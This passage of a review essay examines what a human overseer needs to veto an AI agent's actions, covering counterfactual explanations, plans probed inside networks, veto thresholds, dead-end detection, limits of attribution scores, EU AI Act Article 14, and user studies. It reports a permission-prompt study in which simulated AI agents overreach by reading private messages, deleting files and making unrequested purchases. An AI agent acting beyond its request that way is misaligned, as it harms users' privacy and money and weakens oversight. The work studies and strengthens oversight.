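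The risk estimate can also trigger a veto. If it exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. When Shefin and colleagues attacked the agents in high-risk states, the attacks harmed the unprotected agent most and the agent with the AdvExRL safety policy least. An estimate too crude to describe the agent well can evidently still be useful for blocking actions.

### Which changes would have improved the result

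Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, explain a record of an agent's actions by finding a better sequence that starts from the same state and changes the actions as little as possible. They measure the change as

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

where $a_i$ is the original action, $a'_i$ is the alternative, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. To find such sequences, they train a new policy to maximise its return minus a multiple of $D$.

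One example covers an hour of insulin treatment for a simulated diabetes patient, with a dose every three minutes. The original doses had a return of 12.8. An alternative at a distance of 1.13 from the original had a return of 13.7 and followed a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. A doctor can read this explanation as a different treatment plan.

The main test measured how often at least one of several generated sequences beat the original record. On the lunar lander, the method succeeded in 81% of cases, but rerunning the original policy succeeded in 61%. Much of the method's success may therefore come from having several attempts. When the lander had to follow a fixed rule at low sideways speeds, the success rate fell to 31%. In the diabetes task, all versions of the method did better than reruns. The test sets were small, with 12 records for the lander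 and 18 for diabetes.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for patterns across many episodes. They add a small random shift to every action and record the return. They train a model to summarise each episode in a single number, $Z$, that responds to the shifts as the return does. $Z$ is a sum of contributions from each variable at each time step, so people can plot which values matter and when.

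In a task where an agent swings a pendulum upright, the summary showed that one policy did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Average rewards from the two sides confirmed the difference. A second policy sometimes let the pendulum tip over, and the summary indicated that a more negative torque late in the episode would help. In simulated table tennis, a robot arm did well when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, but badly when it swung forward too early. The summary also marked balls that bounced near the net as difficult, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

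Because the shifts are random, their average effects on the return are causal. Kekić and colleagues also prove that there is only one correct summary, up to scaling and a constant, but the proof requires an exact summary to exist and noise to be additive, which may not be true in real tasks. Small shifts can also miss decisions like whether the van should stop to refuel. Slightly changing its speed never makes it stop, so the summary wouldn't show how much the van could gain by refuelling.

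### Plans inside the network

A policy may compute something like a plan before it acts, and some researchers try to read this plan from the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes on. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the end.

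The experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations for each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when they made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

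A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. They altered the activations to represent "never" on the short route and a first move onto the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random probes:

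| Network layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans, although the effect on boxes in the first layer is fairly weak. The network's layers have the same grid layout as the board, which made the plans easier to locate than they would be in many other policies.

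Researchers have done similar work on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network chooses strong moves even without its usual search. In a chess puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that replacing the activations on the third move's target square with those from an altered position lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of the fifth and seventh moves too, although the probes were less accurate for later moves and the seventh seemed to be near the network's limit.

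A network can compute a good plan and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the chess network Leela favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. A probe could still read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The later layers favoured safe moves over the sacrifices many of the puzzles required.

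To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. An overseer who reads a plan from an intermediate layer should therefore check that the proposed action is the plan's first step.

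### Errors over longer horizons

All these forecasts depend on a model of the world, whether a simulator, a causal graph or what a network has learned from experience. Small errors in the model can add up. If a simulator underestimates the van's fuel use by 5%, the error is hardly noticeable after one step, but after twenty steps it equals a full step's worth of fuel.

Random errors are also more likely in a longer forecast. If each simulated step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a twenty-step forecast is entirely right 82% of the time, and a hundred-step forecast only 37% of the time. Many errors don't affect the result, and the binary search that Li and colleagues used in Pong can locate those that do. But that search compares the simulated episode with a real one, and the overseer has to decide before the real one happens.

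A shorter forecast has less room for such errors, but it can leave out the harm, as a ten-step forecast would for the van. Dong and colleagues evaluated insulin doses over one hour, although they note that insulin acts slowly and its effects last. A plan that looks better over that hour might therefore be worse over the next few hours.

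## What an overseer must know to veto an action

An overseer who has seen a forecast for each action still has to choose between the actions. The choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it matters to the overseer, whose priorities may differ from the agent's.

### The veto rule

Let $a$ be the proposed action and $b$ the fallback. The overseer should veto the action when

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid b] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

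Here $U$ is utility, a number that measures how good the whole course of events is by the overseer's values. Both expectations cover everything that follows, including the policy's later actions. Suppose the fallback at the filling station is to wait ten minutes. If the policy then proposes driving on again and nobody objects, the veto has only delayed the van.

An overseer can reach a different decision using the agent's rewards than using their own values. If the overseer counts an empty tank as a loss of 100, whenever it happens, and refuelling as a loss of 3, they should block "drive on" when the chance of running dry is above 3%. The agent's discount factor of 0.95 reduces the loss from an empty tank to 37.7, which raises the threshold to 8%.

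Now take an action that gains 10 if it goes well and loses 1,000 if it ends in harm, with a fallback worth 0. If the chance of harm is $p$, the action is worth $10(1-p) - 1000p$. This is negative when

$$p > \frac{10}{1010} \approx 0.99\%$$

So the overseer should block the action even if it would go well 98 times out of 100. Most of these vetoes will look like mistakes afterwards, because 98 out of 100 will have stopped something harmless.

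Doctors face the same problem when they have to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a threshold for this in 1975, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate as

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

$B$ is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and $H$ is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For a veto, $B$ is the 1,000 saved when the action would have ended in harm, and $H$ is the 10 lost when it wouldn't have. The formula gives 1/101, which is the same 0.99%.

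Doctors' real thresholds are often far from the calculated ones. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest this is partly because the original model didn't explicitly include how strongly a person weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. An overseer who minds a needless stop twice as much as the figures imply should double $H$, which raises the threshold to 2%.

### Partial protection and reversible harm

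This threshold assumes that blocking always prevents the harm. If the fallback prevents harm in only a share $e$ of the cases where the action would have ended in harm, the threshold becomes $10/(10 + 1000e)$. It is 2% if blocking prevents harm in half of those cases and 9% if it does so in a tenth. If blocking never prevents harm, a veto is never worthwhile.

Reversibility changes the size of the loss. If someone can undo the damage and the total loss is only 50, the threshold rises from 1% to 17%. An agent that is about to delete a file therefore needs much stricter supervision if there is no backup. But the lower loss is realistic only if someone will notice the damage in time to undo it.

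### The last step at which blocking helps

Once the van has passed the last filling station, it can't avoid running out of fuel. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) call a state like this, where a bad outcome is certain whatever happens next, a dead end. They note that the state just before it may be the last chance to prevent the outcome.

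Their method finds dead ends by training a value function on an undiscounted reward of −1 for a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else. If $Q_D^*$ is the value under the best possible later actions, then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action $a$ in state $s$. For the van at the last station, this probability is 1 for driving on and 0 for refuelling. The danger counts in full despite being twenty steps away, whereas the discounted risk estimate used by Shefin and colleagues could shrink it to almost nothing.

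The lowest achievable probability can understate the risk of a real policy. Suppose the second filling station is open after all. Once the van has passed the first station, the lowest achievable probability of running dry is 0, but a van that never stops for fuel will still run dry. An overseer who can step in at the second station can safely let the van pass the first. If nobody will be watching at the second station, the overseer needs the probability under the van's actual policy.

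Fatemi and colleagues tested their method on the hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If these rates apply to the whole test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the flags cover about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived. Survivors make up that much of the flagged group, despite the low false-positive rate, because they far outnumbered the patients who died.

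A warning that is right two times out of three is more than enough for an overseer with a threshold of 1%, but it might not be enough for a doctor, because withholding a treatment can also kill. The records also don't show that the flagged treatments did harm, since doctors may give stronger treatments to patients who are already dying. Fatemi and colleagues leave this causal question for later work, along with a test of whether clinicians agree with the warnings.

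The method also has a safety rule that is much weaker than the veto rule. It limits how often a policy may choose an action to one minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome. An action with a 5% chance of disaster could still be chosen 95% of the time, however severe the disaster.

### When an explanation is worth having

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* observes that a medical test is useful only if the result is likely to affect how doctors manage the patient. The same is true of explanations for an overseer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express this as the value of information, which is how much better the best choice becomes, on average, when a person can see a signal $v$ before choosing:

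$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, v]\Big] - \max_d \mathbb{E}[U \mid d]$$

For an overseer, $d$ is the decision to allow or block the action. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 1,000, and the average chance of harm is 0.5%. The table compares four displays:

| What the overseer sees | Chance of harm after a warning | Chance of harm without one | Best choice | Average result |
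|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | No warnings | 0.5% | Always allow | 4.95 |
| A warning in half of all cases | 0.8% | 0.2% | Always allow | 4.95 |
| A warning in a tenth of all cases | 4% | 0.11% | Block after a warning | 7.99 |
| A perfect forecast | 100% | 0% | Block after a warning | 9.95 |

The warning in the second row is informative, because harm is four times as likely when it appears. But it has no value for this decision, because the 0.8% chance of harm is below the threshold and the overseer should allow the action whether or not the warning appears. The warning in the third row is worth about 3 points per decision.

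Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has a model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. This applies to both a list of SHAP values and a simulated trip based on the same facts, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. A simulation can still help real people, because they can't work out twenty steps of fuel use in their heads. An up-to-date simulator may also include facts that are missing from the van's state, such as the closure of the second station.

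Guo and colleagues estimated how much information different explanations carry about whether a patient needs a biopsy. Perfect use of all the patient's data, including chest X-rays, would improve the average result by about 25% over the best fixed choice. On their own, the explanations carried much less information than the full data, and SHAP and LIME carried less than examples of similar patients. These figures come from a single medical prediction, but researchers could do the same calculation for recorded vetoes.

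### Same scores, opposite decisions

There are two reasons to think that attribution alone can't settle whether to veto an action. Neither argument comes from a published source, so each premise needs checking. The first goes as follows:

1. The scores for an action depend on the policy, the present state and the states that supply replacement values.
2. If the policy and the environment's transitions stay the same, changing only how harmful an outcome is leaves all of these unchanged.
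3. The right decision can change with the size of the harm.
4. Two cases can therefore have identical scores and opposite right decisions.

Suppose a van carries ordinary parcels on Monday and blood for a hospital on Tuesday. On both days, driving on gains 10 if the van doesn't break down, and there is a 2% chance that it does. A breakdown with parcels on board loses 100, so driving on has an expected value of $9.8 - 2 = 7.8$ and the overseer should allow it. A breakdown with blood on board loses 1,000, so driving on has an expected value of $9.8 - 20 = -10.2$ and the overseer should block it. Every saliency score and SHAP value for "drive on" is the same on both days, because the van's state doesn't include the cargo.

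The second premise holds even though a larger penalty in training would have produced a different policy. The overseer is dealing with a finished policy, and the cargo can change after training.

Beechey and colleagues' outcome scores use rewards, so the first premise doesn't hold for them. An engineer could recompute the scores with the overseer's values. But if a policy drives on in every state, safe or not, the scores are all zero, so the overseer still couldn't use them to decide whether to veto an action.

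### Either step or both

The second argument assumes that the overseer knows how bad the harm is and has exact Shapley credits for the steps that cause it. For example, an office agent might be about to leak a confidential file by sending two messages. In one case, it sends the readable file to two outsiders, and either message alone leaks it. In the other, it sends one outsider the encrypted file and then the password, so the leak requires both messages.

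| Messages sent | Leak if either is enough | Leak if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley credit for each message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result of blocking one message | The leak still happens | No leak |

If either of two messages is enough to cause the outcome, each one's Shapley credit is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-0)+(1-1)] = 0.5$. If both are necessary, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(0-0)+(1-0)] = 0.5$. The credits are equal because each one averages the message's contributions over both orders in which the messages can be added. A veto depends only on the difference a message makes when the other one is sent, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

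Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation have long used a similar pair of cases. *Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one case, either match alone would burn the forest down, and in the other, the fire needs both. Under the "but-for" test used in law, a match counts as a cause only if the fire would not have happened without it. Both matches therefore count as causes when the fire needs both, but neither does when one is enough.

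*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) extends the test to sets of events. When either match is enough to start the fire, the cause is the pair of matches, and each match is only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a responsibility score that gives each match 1/2 when either is enough and 1 when the fire needs both. A score of 1/2 means that preventing the fire would have required two changes, which an overseer needs to know.

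Woydt and colleagues' algorithm finds every cause of an event in this sense, but it needs a complete causal model. They tested it on random models with up to 15 variables. The computation can grow exponentially with model size, so the algorithm is far from able to handle a long episode.

Necessity and sufficiency are a simpler way to separate the cases. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures each separately for a model's features. It tests necessity by changing one feature and checking whether the output can change, and sufficiency by fixing that feature, varying the others, and checking whether the output stays the same. In the office example, each message is sufficient but unnecessary in the first case, and necessary but insufficient in the second.

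Adding a score for each pair of steps to the Shapley values can distinguish the two cases when there are two messages, but it is an indirect way to find out what happens if the overseer blocks one. The score is the result of sending both messages minus the sum of the results of sending each alone, which is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

A veto can also be worthwhile when either message alone would cause the leak, provided the overseer blocks the other one too. The overseer therefore has to know about the second message when deciding on the first. If one outsider already has the readable file, blocking the other message won't prevent the leak.

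### When the policy relies on an irrelevant cue

Supporters of attribution can reply that overseers usually know the possible harms already. An experienced dispatcher knows how much harm a breakdown on this road would do, but not whether to trust the van's proposal. If the scores show that the proposal depends mainly on a roadside advert and hardly at all on the fuel level, the dispatcher can no longer treat it as evidence that the van has enough fuel. If this raises the dispatcher's estimate of the chance of harm from 0.5% to 3%, the scores are useful because they change the right decision in the example with a 1% threshold.

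This is a good reply, and it means that attribution can sometimes be useful for a veto, but the cue may not show up in the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues say their impossibility theorem covers the search for irrelevant cues, and they warn that a score of zero doesn't generally mean the model ignores a feature. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. A more reliable test would be to change the advert in the van's input and check whether the proposal changes.

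Relying on an irrelevant cue also doesn't make a particular action wrong. Suppose that on familiar roads, the van lacks enough fuel only one time in a thousand when the advert appears. The chance of harm is then 0.1%, so the overseer should allow the van to drive on. On a new road, the van lacks enough fuel one time in ten when the advert appears, so the overseer should block the same proposal. The attribution scores could be identical on both roads. Similarly, the Amidar agent's sensitivity to the displayed score didn't prevent good play until experimenters altered the score.

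Discovering such a cue is therefore a better reason to distrust the policy in new conditions than to veto a single action. The operator might keep the van on familiar roads, retrain the policy, or require approval for every trip elsewhere. To decide whether to veto this trip, the overseer still needs to know how well the cue matches actual conditions on the road.

### What a useful explanation contains

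The veto rule implies that an overseer needs five things:

1. A forecast of what will happen under the action and under the fallback. Both forecasts should cover the same period, include the policy's later actions, and extend far enough to include any delayed harm.
2. The chance of severe harm under each option, with its uncertainty.
3. The deadline for blocking, including whether the overseer will have another chance and whether the fallback will still work then.
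4. The facts the forecast rests on, such as the fuel level, the rate of fuel use and which filling stations are open.
5. Evidence that similar forecasts have been right.

Uncertainty about a simulator's accuracy can be enough to change the decision to veto an action. Suppose the simulator estimates a 0.5% chance of harm, but there is a 5% chance that its map is out of date, in which case the chance of harm is 20%. The overall chance is $0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 20\%$, or about 1.5%. An overseer who vetoes any action with more than a 1% chance of harm should block this one, even though the simulator's estimate is below that threshold.

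The overseer also needs to know how many runs were simulated. If the true chance of harm is 1%, a hundred runs will all go well 37% of the time, so a hundred successes are weak evidence of safety. With 300 runs, that chance falls to 5%. But more runs can't correct an outdated map, which is one reason to list the facts behind the forecast. A dispatcher who knows that the second station has closed can correct a forecast that lists it as open, but couldn't tell from a bare figure of 0.5% that the forecast had counted on that station.

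Vetoes make it harder to build a track record for forecasts, because nobody learns what would have happened after a blocked action. The forecasts of greatest danger are therefore the hardest to check. Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing early parts of a forecast, such as the predicted fuel level after five steps, on trips that went ahead.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar list by different reasoning in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. The necessary knowledge includes the system's present state, the possible risks and benefits, the available ways to intervene, and the effects of each intervention. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, which fits the veto rule, because an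 overseer only has to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

Sterz and colleagues also explain that a person with only a few seconds may not be able to learn enough to decide, and that a person has no real power to intervene if the option disappears in a fraction of a second. Even a complete explanation is useless if it takes five minutes to read and the van will pass the station in two minutes.

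### The EU's human-oversight requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for hiring and policing. It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. Systems already on the market by those dates generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

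The amendment didn't change Article 14 itself. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its more specific provisions match the overseer's needs only in part:

| What the overseer needs | Closest provision in Article 14 |
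|---|---|
| Forecasts under the action and the fallback | A stop procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state" |
| The chance of severe harm | Understanding the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" |
| The deadline for blocking | No specific provision |
| The facts behind the forecast | Being able "to correctly interpret" the output |
| Evidence of past accuracy | Understanding the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" |

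The requirement for a safe state is valuable because it makes the provider consider what happens after a stop. The article also lets the overseer "disregard, override or reverse" an output, but doesn't specifically require comparing what would follow from each choice. Unlike the five items, it includes the point that overseers should be aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

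The provision on interpreting outputs mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available", so a provider might offer a SHAP plot to meet it, but an overseer couldn't decide from the plot alone whether to block an action. The general requirement for effective oversight may be stricter. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 14 as giving people a corrective role outside the main chain of decisions, and argues that having them present isn't enough.

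Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a possible checklist with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. An auditor can quickly confirm that the van has a stop button, but to find out whether its overseers know when to press it, the auditor would have to test them on realistic cases, including some in which the van has already passed the last filling station.

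## How people decide when shown explanations

Experiments on explanations measure different things, and success on one measure is easy to mistake for success on another. People may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the agent, or predict the agent well without stopping more of its bad actions. An overseer has to stop bad actions and let good ones through, but few experiments have measured both.

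### Blocking an agent while it learns

In a 2017 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for four and a half hours. In Pong, they kept the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, because the researchers had chosen to count going there as a "catastrophe". In Space Invaders, they stopped the agent from shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner they tried to keep it from dying on the first level.

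The overseers could avert all of these catastrophes at the last moment, so they needed neither a forecast nor an explanation of the agent's choice. The researchers expected their method to be less useful where that isn't possible, as in some car accidents.

Even these easy cases took a lot of work, and the researchers estimated that the same procedure would require years of human time for some other Atari games.

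### Permission prompts for AI agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people use the permission prompts of AI agents that handle email, travel and payments. In August 2026, 113 people without a software background each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

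The experiment compared three arrangements:

1. In the first group, 34 people approved or denied every action.
2. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed 8 and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the 44 participants.
3. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They then received prompts only for actions under an "ask" rule.

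Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. The table shows how often people approved the overreaching actions when asked:

| Overreaching action | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
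| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts for overreaching actions | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

These are percentages of prompts, not of people. The last column needs care because someone who chose "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so the people who did get one were probably more willing to approve it. But this can't fully explain the group's higher rate. Counting the actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, 148 of the group's 245 overreaching actions (60%) went ahead, still well above the other two groups.

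The percentages also come from a sample that was only partly randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the own-rules group. These recruits didn't create the difference, since in the original randomised sample of 94, the own-rules group already blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything and 19 points less than the model-review group. In the full sample, the gaps were 20 and 14.5 points, and only the 20-point gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

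Yan interprets this as people being willing to state a preference but not to commit to it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postpones the decision, though it looks cautious. When prompted, people often said yes, and participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Some had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action, yet they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that later came up as prompts.

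This explains why the rules settled so little in advance, but not why people with rules approved more of what they were asked about. Yan acknowledges that the study can't explain the higher approval rate. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected.

In the model-review group, 7 of 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for the people who approved everything, so a prompt was a much stronger sign of overreach. If participants noticed this, it didn't make them more careful.

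People who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and only 6% of the required ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. Some of their approvals of overreaching actions were reasonable, since a call to confirm a flight is outside the request but hardly dangerous. The actions were simulated, so nobody risked their own money or privacy.

All three groups reported a high degree of control but blocked different amounts of overreach, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well people were protected. Yan didn't compare prompts with and without an explanation. The study therefore shows how people use a veto, but not whether explanations improve their decisions.

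### Doctors and a sepsis-treatment policy

Sepsis treatment is the closest tested case to the van's problem. Doctors repeatedly adjust fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), whose effects develop over time, and a doctor can refuse what a policy recommends. One such policy is the AI Clinician, which researchers trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends doses for each state.

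Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether explaining these recommendations changes what doctors prescribe. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors a series of patient records and asked what doses they would give over the next hour. For some patients, a doctor saw only the record. For others, the doctor also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table shows how far the average prescription moved from what doctors chose with the record alone:

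| Information added to the record | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no additional effect. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher didn't follow the explained advice more closely.

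But this explanation was unlikely to help anyone judge a dose. It listed the five features on which the patient was most typical of the assigned state. This helps explain why the software assigned that state, but not why the recommended dose is right for such patients or what it will do to them. Some doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible. The experiment also measured influence, not the quality of decisions, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

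#### Would the doctor stop the dose?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring vetoes. The researchers put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients, and for each one chose doses and then saw a recommendation that the researchers had made up. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme underdoses or overdoses. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

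The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's abstract says 92% for unsafe doses, but this includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. The 29% doesn't, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which is far more than any hospital would tolerate. If only one in a hundred were unsafe and doctors reacted the same way, they would stop about 8 unsafe doses and 287 safe ones in every thousand recommendations. That might be acceptable here, because the fallback is a dose the doctor considers better, but it would be a serious problem if every needless stop delayed treatment. Doctors might also become less watchful if unsafe doses were rare.

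The experiment also tested whether doctors would stand by a veto. After each doctor decided about one of the unsafe doses, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to allowing it.

Did the explanations help the doctors to recognise unsafe doses? Four appeared with every recommendation:

- a description of how its Q-value compared with those of the alternatives
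- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three most influential training examples

All the doctors saw explanations, so the stopping rates can't show whether the explanations affected their decisions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides a hint, because it recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks when the recommendation was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few doctors.

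Doctors' ratings again predicted their behaviour poorly. They gave the list of training examples more attention than any other explanation, after adjusting for its size on the screen, but rated it well below the explanations as a whole.

The doctors may not have needed an explanation, because they had just chosen their own doses and an extreme recommendation would have stood out. A harder test would use a dose that looks normal but harms the patient two days later. The experiment included no such cases, and the doctors made only one decision per patient, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge is unlike real treatment.

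### Describing and predicting game-playing agents

In most studies of game-playing agents, people can't stop anything. Researchers ask them to describe an agent or predict its next move.

#### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent made 14 decisions about which of four objects to attack, and participants predicted each choice before seeing it. One group then saw saliency maps, which the researchers introduced as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's predicted return into parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

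Participants who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better afterwards than those who had seen neither. Reward bars seemed to account for more of the improvement than saliency maps, whose own effect was not statistically significant.

No display led to the best predictions throughout, and nobody's accuracy improved with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together, even though everyone had at least eight minutes per decision, far more than an overseer of the van would have.

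Reward bars did help eight participants find a flaw in the agent, and everyone who noticed it had seen the bars. The agent greatly overestimated the danger of hitting its own side because it had sometimes done so at random during training. Finding this flaw is useful to an engineer, but an overseer would have had little to block, since the flaw apparently didn't lead the agent to attack its own side unless it had no other choice.

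#### Choosing which moments to show

People who watch an agent for a short time may never see the situations that matter. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people short clips of three Pac-Man agents with different goals. Some people saw moments sampled at random from the agents' play, while others saw moments that an algorithm selected for large differences between the Q-values of the available actions. About half of each group also saw saliency maps.

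The selected clips made people significantly better at identifying which objects mattered to each agent, and people liked them more. The clips also made people who weren't shown saliency maps better at choosing the stronger agent. Saliency maps made no significant difference, although there were signs that they helped people describe strategies when combined with the selected clips. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant wondered whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area.

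This suggests that choosing when to ask for an overseer's attention may matter more than adding a heat map. The same algorithm would probably select the filling station if the van's Q-values were accurate, because driving on is much worse there than stopping. But if the van had trained while the second station was open, its Q-values for stopping and driving on would be close together, and the algorithm could easily miss the most dangerous moment of the trip.

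#### Causal chains and risk estimates

Madumal and colleagues found the clearest improvement in prediction, using explanations that link an action to the agent's goal through a chain of causes. They split 120 people into four equal groups and asked them to predict a StarCraft II agent's next action in eight clips. A correct answer scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8.

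| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal chain | 10.20 |

The simpler causal chains were significantly better than no explanation and better than the list of variables. But people who saw them didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher or trust the agent significantly more than the other groups did, so a survey of opinions alone might not have shown the benefit.

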